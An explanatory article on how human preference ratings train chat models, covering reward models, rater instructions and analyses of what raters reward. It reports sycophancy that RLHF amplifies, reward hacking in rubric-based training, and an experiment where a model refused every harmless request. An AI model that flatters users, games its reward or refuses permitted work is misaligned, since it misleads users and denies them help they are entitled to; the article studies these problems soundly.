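# What human raters reward in chat models: helpfulness, safety, supportiveness and the gap to user welfare

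## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show a person two answers to the same message, record which one the person prefers, and adjust the model until it produces more answers of the preferred kind. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and it is now one of a larger set of techniques called post-training.

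A language model needs post-training to become an assistant because its first phase of training teaches it to predict the next word of text from the web, so it continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama, answered in two sentences.

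Responses are harder to judge when a question has no right answer, so developers ask people which one a chat model should give. In an invented example, a user skipped a sister's wedding to go on a work trip and asks the model to say that this was the right thing to do. Answer A says that the user's career matters and the choice was sound. Answer B is kind about how hard the choice must have been, but raises how the sister may have felt that day. Answer C gives no judgement and suggests talking to a counsellor.

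### From a choice to a score

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the language model GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Hired labellers wrote good answers by hand to some of about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the message the model has to answer) and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
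2. Labellers ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score.
3. The first model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model towards answers that score well.

In the third step, the reward model scores every response in place of human raters. This makes the method affordable, but it is also why the reward model's errors matter so much.

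The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. These comparisons were the main test of the trained model, and they relied on the same sort of judgement that had been used to train it.

The second step uses preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Rankings are a quick way to collect these, since a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons are popular because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In some interfaces, raters also record how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, used an eight-point scale in early work but reduced each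 rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose 100 raters compare the affirming Answer A with the kind but questioning Answer B, and 65 prefer A. Turning the formula round gives the score gap:

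$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

An even split would give a gap of 0, and a vote of 90 to 10 a gap of about 2.2.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all comparisons. For the 100 votes above, that average is 0.693 if the model scores A and B equally. It reaches its minimum, 0.647, when A scores about 0.62 higher than B, because that gap predicts the 65% share of votes A received. At a gap of 3, the average rises to 1.10 because the model gives too low a probability to the 35 votes for B.

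A real dataset contains many different pairs of answers, rarely with as many as a hundred votes on any one pair, and the reward model learns which features of a text are associated with winning. If affirming answers win slightly more often in conversations about quarrels, resignations and break-ups, the reward model will tend to score an affirming answer about a wedding slightly higher too, even if no rater ever saw an answer about a wedding.

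Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the formula's predictions, so a high score means only that an answer beats the alternatives, even if all of them are poor. The scores also predict preferences between answers that raters haven't compared directly. If 80 of 100 raters prefer B to the counsellor answer C, the gap between those two scores is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Adding this to the gap between A and B gives a gap of about 2.01 between A and C. Even if no rater has compared A with C, the reward model will predict that 88 of 100 people prefer A.

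The score does not record the reasons behind the votes. Some of the 65 may have chosen A for its warmth, some because it was shorter, and others because they would have taken the work trip themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of an answer the rater used, and calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

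The third step can be written in one line. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the common form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The chat model $\pi$ answers the prompt $x$ with $y$, and training adjusts the model to raise its average reward. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes towards high-scoring answers. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty for drifting smaller. Developers can also apply pressure without further training by drawing $N$ answers and showing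 the user only the one with the highest score, and a larger $N$ means more pressure. Strong pressure can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large one in the model.

### Who does the rating

Most of the published method relies on paid raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. Such raters work from rating criteria, which are written instructions on what to look for and which good qualities to put first when they conflict. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and describes a contract of around $500,000 as small. He also lists an open question about whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

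Expert raters have training in the subject of the conversation, such as a physician for medical questions or a family therapist for the wedding. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists them separately from ordinary annotators because the choice of labeller determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If no rater can tell good family advice from pleasant advice, the reward model can't learn the difference. Developers also use in-house experts to help decide whether to release a model, which is a separate task from labelling training data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), experienced model designers talk to each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".

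The third source is the product's users. A user feedback signal is a user's reaction to the deployed model, such as a thumbs-up, that the developer uses to train or choose models. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Before a launch, it also gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they use the product.

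Users know what they meant by a question, which contractors have to guess. But users also have a stake in the answer. In the wedding case, the person rating the answer is the one who asked to hear that they were right. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's creators, with prompting the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery. A third party avoids that problem but has to guess what the user meant.

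### What developers now combine with human ratings

Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward, and at some companies they are a small part of it. OpenAI said in 2025 that its reward signals covered whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published specification of model behaviour, and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

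Automatic checks are the most dependable addition where they apply. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the usual domains, since a program can compare the output with a known solution. A program can also check that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but it can't check answers to questions of personal judgment, such as whether someone should have gone to a wedding.

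AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Lambert estimates that such a label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased.

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An AI judge marks the answer on each criterion, and the training system combines the marks into one reward. Whoever writes the rubric, human or model, therefore largely decides which answers are rewarded. For the wedding prompt, Answer B would beat Answer A if the rubric included "acknowledges that the choice was hard" and "mentions the sister's point of view", but A would win if the only criterion were "gives the reassurance the user asked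 for".

Recent models combine these methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, uses fixed rules, trained reward models that give a score, and language models acting as judges. According to the report, rules are precise but narrow, trained reward models are efficient but easy to exploit, and AI judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. Its developers also use answers written by human experts as examples of style, because models trained only on model output drift towards wordy, formulaic prose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the chat model itself judges answers, using rubric-guided data and only a small set of human annotations.

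The leading American companies do not disclose how much human comparison data they use. Lambert reports that they treat this data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still use it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward models built on preferences, which work for almost any task but can be opaque, and automatic checks, which are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can verify.

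Rubrics are easier to read than a single score, but they still allow reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is supposed to track does not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that AI judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the model from before the training. The gains were mostly on criteria about whether something is present in the answer, such as completeness. A more accurate judge did not eliminate reward hacking where the rubric left out important faults.

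Some human judgement about what makes a good answer therefore still shapes how models are trained for personal conversations. It may enter through a vote, a rubric, or the tendencies of an AI judge.

### What the ratings are supposed to capture

Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked or needs, as the rater judges it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers did not write most of the prompts and could misread what a user intended. Raters may also disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that it can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater has to decide whether to prefer answer A, which does what the user asked, or answer B, which may do more of what the user needs.

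Safety is the degree to which an answer avoids causing or assisting harm. Older papers use the term "harmlessness", and Ouyang and colleagues include psychological and social harm as well as physical harm. Answer C, which gives a referral, looks like the safe choice, but a user who wanted to talk might disagree.

Supportiveness is how warm, understanding and encouraging an answer is. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A supportive one says the stress is normal, suggests a single practice run and tells them it's fine to rest. Both give much the same practical advice. Some developers now train for supportiveness directly. *GLM-5*, for example, lists "emotional intelligence", meaning empathetic, insightful and natural-sounding answers, as an objective alongside correctness.

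Supportiveness is easily confused with sycophancy, which is endorsing a user's beliefs or actions when the facts or sound judgement do not warrant it. Answers A and B are both supportive, but only A endorses the decision. Even A's "you did the right thing" may be fair rather than sycophantic if the trip saved the user's job and the sister had told them to go. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only agreement with a false belief, which makes sycophancy measurable but leaves out most questions like this one.

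User welfare is how the user's life goes after the conversation, including health, relationships, accurate beliefs and independence. A rater who sees one exchange cannot observe it. The user might read Answer A, feel relieved and never ring the sister. Answer B might lead to an apology, or the user might take it as another reproach and ring nobody. These things happen weeks later and depend on facts about the family that are not in the prompt. Often there is no outcome to observe, because both answers were generated for comparison and nobody acted on either.

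Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked about things labellers could see in the text, such as sexual or violent content. Their training procedure also does not account for what happens after the answer. The model receives a prompt, gives one answer and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. A user who gives a thumbs-up knows more about their own situation than a labeller does, but usually rates the answer within moments of reading it, before acting on it.

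## What raters are told to reward

Most public rating criteria come from research papers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long statements of how their models should behave, but seldom publish the instructions they give to raters. The public documents differ on two points that matter for personal conversations: whether helpfulness or safety comes first, and where a rater should give credit for warmth.

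### Which quality comes first

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers different priorities for training and evaluation. When labellers ranked answers to train the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. Doing the same in training would have required hard design decisions, such as when the model should refuse a user, and the team left those for later work.

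As an exception, the evaluation instructions let labellers prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject. Those subjects included therapy, medical advice and legal advice. The wedding question is hard to classify because it is about an ordinary family quarrel, but a rater could reasonably see it as a request for counselling and hold Answer A's reassurance to the stricter standard.

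Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. In 2022 its researchers collected one set of conversations for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and largely left raters to decide what the two words meant. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's raters wrote the user's messages and picked the better of two replies in one mode, and the worse of two in a second mode meant to draw out harmful behaviour. Raters never had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness under a written rule, but Anthropic trained a single reward model on both sets of choices.

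Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind thought that broad words such as "toxicity" were too ambiguous for raters, so they broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules for their model, Sparrow. One rule was to suggest a doctor instead of offering medical advice, and another was to assume nothing about the user that the conversation didn't support. Raters did two jobs. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they tried to get the model to break a given rule, then reported whether it had. Training rewarded the model for replies that raters would prefer and penalized it for likely rule-breaking.

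The annotation guide for Safe RLHF, a training method from Peking University, takes the separation further. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had raters work in two stages:

1. Raters marked each question and answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm that runs from hate speech and theft to self-harm and child abuse. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any kind on the list.
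2. Raters ranked two answers to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness, and treated each ranking as if the other did not exist.

Helpfulness here means a reply's clarity, relevance and quality, whatever its content. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized reply ranks higher on helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher on harmlessness.

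Raters who follow this guide never decide which quality matters more. The training procedure decides it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the chat model's adjustable parameters, and $J_R$ is the average helpfulness score of its answers. $J_C$ is their average harm score plus a constant that the developers choose. A larger constant makes the limit stricter. This constant does much to set the balance between helpfulness and safety in Safe RLHF, whereas InstructGPT set it with a sentence in the instructions.

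Raters find it hard to judge helpfulness separately from harm. When Dai and colleagues first consulted their annotation team, they found that crowdworkers could struggle to understand "artificially decoupled preference dimensions". This is unsurprising, since few people would call advice on murder helpful, however good it was. The researchers wrote one guide to the kinds of harm and another explaining the difference between the two rankings. They also kept only about 70 of some 200 candidates, after a test in which annotators had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

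All three wedding answers would probably pass the first stage, because its list was made for dangerous requests and none of the answers involves crime, abuse or hatred. A rater who thought Answer A let the user off too easily would have to reflect that in one of the two rankings, and neither ranking's definition gives much guidance on how to do so.

### When the instructions run out

Raters still have to use their own judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from an experiment in which raters ranked possible replies to messages about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

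Mu and colleagues use the case to show how underspecified instructions leave raters to rely on their personal biases. They mention it in a single sentence and give no count, so it is evidence that the mistake happens but little evidence of how often. The mistake is easy to make because a hotline number looks responsible, and a rater in the United States may not think about where the user lives. The InstructGPT instructions had included a reminder to labellers about this kind of mistake, noting that "the president" need not mean the American president.

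A second gap in the same project did more damage. The researchers asked raters to collect four varied answers to each prompt and score each answer from 1 to 7. In a simplified version of the rule for requests the model should refuse, a short apology with a statement that the model can't help scores 7. An answer loses a point for each fault, so a refusal that is both judgemental and long-winded would score 5. Any answer with forbidden content scores 1.

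For harmless requests, raters should have included some needless refusals and scored them low, so that the reward model could learn that refusing is sometimes wrong. The researchers asked raters for variety but didn't specify how often to include a refusal. Only a third of the data for harmless requests contained one, and the full set had three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test set, even though the safety data was only about 1% of the reward model's training data. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

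The raters knew the policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months, so inexperience doesn't explain the failure. The project also ran weekly audits to look for gaps in the instructions, but nobody noticed the problem until the model had finished training.

Mu and colleagues responded by turning the criteria into yes-or-no statements for an AI judge, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". This leaves less to the judge's interpretation. They add that the method suits behaviour that is easy to describe in explicit rules and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. Advice about a sister's wedding is closer to the essay, because it is much harder to write a rule for whether the answer is fair to the sister than for whether it mentions her.

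### Where warmth earns credit

Several of these documents give helpfulness and harmlessness their own rankings or scores, but supportiveness has none. Raters can reward it only under another heading, which varies by document.

InstructGPT's instructions list kindness, consideration and respect as examples of harmless behaviour. OpenAI's 2024 rules call for warmth in only one situation, when a user asks for methods of self-harm. The ideal reply then declines with an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. For most other requests the model should refuse, the ideal reply is brief.

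Researchers at Tsinghua University and Apple told annotators to count emotional support as evidence of harmlessness. For *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), annotators chose which of two answers was less likely to cause physical, emotional, psychological or social harm "to anyone involved". Their guide listed five points to consider, including a preference for advice that promotes healing or constructive outcomes and the statement that "responses offering support or professional help are less harmful". The researchers used the annotators' choices, on 1,000 pairs of answers, to check an automatic labelling method, not to train a model.

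Under this guide, Answer C gets credit for suggesting a counsellor and Answer A for being supportive. Answer B may get credit under the third point, because it could lead to a reconciliation. The guide gives no way to rank these merits, and it doesn't distinguish support for a person from support for what the person did.

An example from the same paper shows why that matters. A user who has been badly hurt by someone wants help to break up that person's marriage. One reply begins by offering to help the user get revenge, then recommends a divorce lawyer and counselling. The other suggests spreading rumours and sending anonymous letters, and also recommends a counsellor. The first reply does clearly better on the paper's automatic score and is less dangerous, though it still endorses revenge. The fourth point doesn't distinguish the two replies, because both recommend professional help.

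*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later version of Safe RLHF for models that also take images, makes empathy part of the top score for harmlessness. The criteria come from a prompt for an AI judge, not from instructions to human raters. The judge scores helpfulness from 0 to 3 and harmlessness from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 on both scales. A refusal that gives some reason or points the user towards something safer can get 1 for harmlessness. An answer needs a "comprehensive, empathetic explanation" to get 3, and brief refusals that lack significant analysis or empathy can't get 2 or 3.

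Under OpenAI's rule from the year before, described in Mu and colleagues, the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a criminal request earns 7 out of 7, and extra length loses points. The same reply gets zero under the criteria in Ji and colleagues, so models trained on the two sets of criteria would learn opposite habits. Both sets come from work on safety, and both are defensible, since a short refusal can't lecture the user and a longer one may talk them out of a bad idea.

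Ji and colleagues also tell the judge to ignore length, but their prompt repeatedly reserves high marks for depth and detail. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. A long answer calls this unethical and recommends communication, collaboration and empathy. It beats a one-line refusal on both scales, even though the helpfulness scale is supposed to ignore ethics and measure how well the answer meets the request. If detail earns credit on both scales, they can measure much the same thing. Answer C might get 1 for helpfulness here, the score for declining to answer but offering a useful next step.

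DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a model for answering factual questions, forbid some kinds of warmth. They include "Do not build a relationship to the user" and a ban on claiming to have feelings or opinions. Glaese and colleagues based these rules on research about the risk that people may rely too much on a system that seems human, or use it unsafely. An answer that told the user "I'm proud of you for making a hard choice" would break at least the rule about feelings. These rules interfere little with answering factual questions, but they would be much harder to apply to a model that people use for company.

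### Whose opinion counts

The instructions for Meta's Community Alignment dataset told raters to use only their own opinion, whereas raters using the criteria described so far apply a standard that someone else wrote. The Community Alignment raters were to rank answers by how well they fit their "personal preferences, values, and interests", and to ignore news articles, social media trends, and what the company or anyone else might value. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected the dataset in two waves in 2025, from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

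Raters in Community Alignment are following the instructions correctly when they choose Answer A because they would have taken the work trip themselves. Most rating criteria would treat that as bias, but the researchers wanted to learn how people's values differ. They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their religious faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Rating both answers on a single scale for supportiveness would mean favoring one group's preference.

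Researchers supplied the opening prompts, but raters wrote every later message themselves. Raters were therefore often judging replies to their own words, and they were told to follow their own taste. A rater who likes being agreed with is supposed to reward agreement, and the instructions don't tell raters to consider whether it is deserved.

*CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models fit the values of particular communities, gives nearly the opposite instruction. Its three annotators had to avoid personal bias and judge only by a written profile of the community, though they could call a tie. This removes the annotators' own taste, but if a community tends to side with whoever is telling the story, an answer that does the same will match the profile well.

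Some raters are told to score sycophancy. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three graduate students scored answers to posts from r/AmItheAsshole, an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used three five-point rubrics for social sycophancy, with the same wording that the study gave to its AI judges. The study used the scores to evaluate models, not to train them.

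### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The two companies' most detailed public criteria are statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, which it published in its present form in January 2026.

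Both documents reject pleasing the user as a goal in itself. The February 2025 version of the Spec says the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. OpenAI's summary says the models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. An October 2025 revision added a section on real-world ties to discourage language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

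The Spec also lets developers and users override most of its guidelines, so it is somewhat unclear how the model should respond if the user who skipped the wedding asks outright for reassurance. The model could treat the request as the user's choice and give the reassurance, or it could push back.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to weigh the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and warns against flattery and encouraging people to use the model more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If a user comes to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to.

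These aims are much closer to user welfare than anything in the rating instructions. But a rater comparing two answers needs a rule for recognizing "long-term flourishing", and neither document supplies one. Writing such a rule takes a lot of work. In the procedure Mu and colleagues describe, researchers turn a policy into specific instructions with examples, then revise the instructions as raters misread them. The models may also fall short of these aims. OpenAI calls the Spec a "north star" and has released a set of tests to measure how well its models follow it.

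### What the instructions cover and what they leave out

The table lists questions that a rater could ask about an answer to a personal message, and where the published documents raise them.

| Question about the answer | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Does it do what the user asked, clearly and fully? | InstructGPT, Dai and colleagues, Ji and colleagues |
| Does it cause or assist harm? | Nearly all the training criteria. Zhang and colleagues leave it to each rater's own values |
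| Is it warm or empathetic? | Never on a scale of its own. It counts towards harmlessness in Liu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, and towards the style of self-harm refusals in Mu and colleagues |
| Does it flatter the user or take their side too easily? | The evaluation rubrics in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. The Model Spec and the constitution include it as an aim |
| Could it harm people other than the user? | InstructGPT and Liu and colleagues in general terms, and Dai and colleagues through kinds of harm such as child abuse |
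| Is it fair to an absent person whose side of the story is missing? | None of the instructions for rating training data |
| Does it encourage dependence on the model? | Indirectly in the relationship rule from Glaese and colleagues. The Model Spec and the constitution include it as an aim |
| Will the user regret following it some weeks later? | None of the rating instructions. The constitution comes closest, with its test of whether a person would endorse their reliance on reflection |

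## What raters actually choose: analyses of preference data

Developers rarely record why a rater preferred an answer, so researchers try to infer the reasons from the choices. For each pair of answers in a preference dataset, they describe how the two differ, then look for differences that predict which one the rater chose.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, is the best-known analysis of this kind. It used 15,000 pairs of answers drawn at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic collected from its raters in 2022. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 qualities, or whether the two were equal. The qualities included truthfulness, empathy, politeness, humour, concision, an authoritative tone, and agreement with the beliefs and preferences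 the user had stated or implied.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each quality a weight:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of quality $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that quality shifts the odds, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula includes all the qualities together, so the agreement weight measures the effect of agreement when two answers are equally truthful, polite and so on.

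No single quality changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56% (a weight of about 0.24). Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the two effects oppose each other when an answer agrees more with the user but is less truthful.

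The result held up when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time, and when they dropped individual qualities from the list. The full set of labels predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held out from the regression. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

The control for truthfulness depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels, so a response with an error that GPT-4 missed would count as truthful. The regression also doesn't distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right.

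Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the user was always wrong. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between a reply that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed. To get persuasive replies, they generated 4,096 candidates for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters had not stated the mistaken belief themselves, so their errors seem to come more from failing to spot a falsehood than from enjoying flattery.

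The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a reply that agreed with the user's misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and less often overall. Much of the preference for agreeing replies over bare corrections was therefore probably due to the missing explanation, not the agreement itself.

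### When the user is wrong

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in existing data. An AI grader gave the claims in each user's message labels such as valid, invalid or contested, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the grader's judgement of whether an answer had agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

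The researchers applied the grader to about 42,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers) and Meta's Community Alignment. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
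|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

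The wedding question belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on the facts about the family. In HH-RLHF, the preference for validation nearly disappears when the user's moral claim is invalid. Some of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset may therefore come from raters rewarding answers that agreed with users who were right, as helpful answers should. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because visitors favoured validation most when it was least deserved. The preference there also grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

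The figure of 23.4 may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group of about that size would have a margin of error of around 13 points. The reported margins are also raw differences, so an answer that validates the user may win because it is longer or better written.

Raters in Community Alignment hardly rewarded agreement, which is surprising because their instructions left them free to do so if they enjoyed it. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all the answers, with instructions to express different values, so raters were often choosing between answers that differed in content and not in how far they sided with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters in a study about values may also judge more carefully than visitors to a website. Bhattacharjee's team did this work at Meta, which built Community Alignment,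 and one member, Smitha Milli, worked on both projects.

### Refusals

The studies above tested qualities that researchers had picked in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm find the qualities, in four steps:

1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's.
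2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each of these differences using a few features from a list of 32. About four features were active in a typical pair.
3. A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in words. A second model tested the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded features whose descriptions didn't fit.
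4. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. This may be partly because the method uses the answers but not the user's message, so a feature such as "agrees with the user" would be hard to detect.

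The datasets conflicted most over refusals. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a sexual or otherwise toxic request and the other fulfilled it, and visitors nearly always voted for the one that fulfilled it. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, the reduction for fulfilling a harmful request was 34 points.

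Differences in instructions probably explain much of this. Anthropic and the Peking University group both asked raters to judge harmlessness, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena have typed a request and want an answer. The prompts matter too, since people who ask for violent fiction are unlikely to vote for a refusal. Developers commonly mix these datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory judgments.

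Movva and colleagues showed that such votes affect what a reward model learns. They trained one on the Chatbot Arena data, and it picked the safe answer out of four 8.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again, it picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time, with no loss on other skills.

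Raters also often punish answers that decline to take a side, which is different from refusing a dangerous request. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, answers that wouldn't give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points. In HH-RLHF, answers that deflected or expressed uncertainty also lost 14 points. Answer C, which gives no judgement about the wedding and suggests a counsellor, would probably lose in most of these datasets.

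### Warmth and reassurance

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested whether raters reward validation in answers to requests for personal advice. They found 1,404 such requests in three datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 in UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI. They used GPT-4o to mark the preferred and rejected answers on four yes-or-no measures from ELEPHANT, their test of how far models protect a user's self-image.

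Preferred answers more often gave emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy without criticism, and more often used indirect language, such as "you might consider". Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how often answers accepted the user's framing of the problem, or in how often they suggested ways of coping but no action. The 2026 version of the study, *ELEPHANT*, also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. It covers four datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences in it as small.

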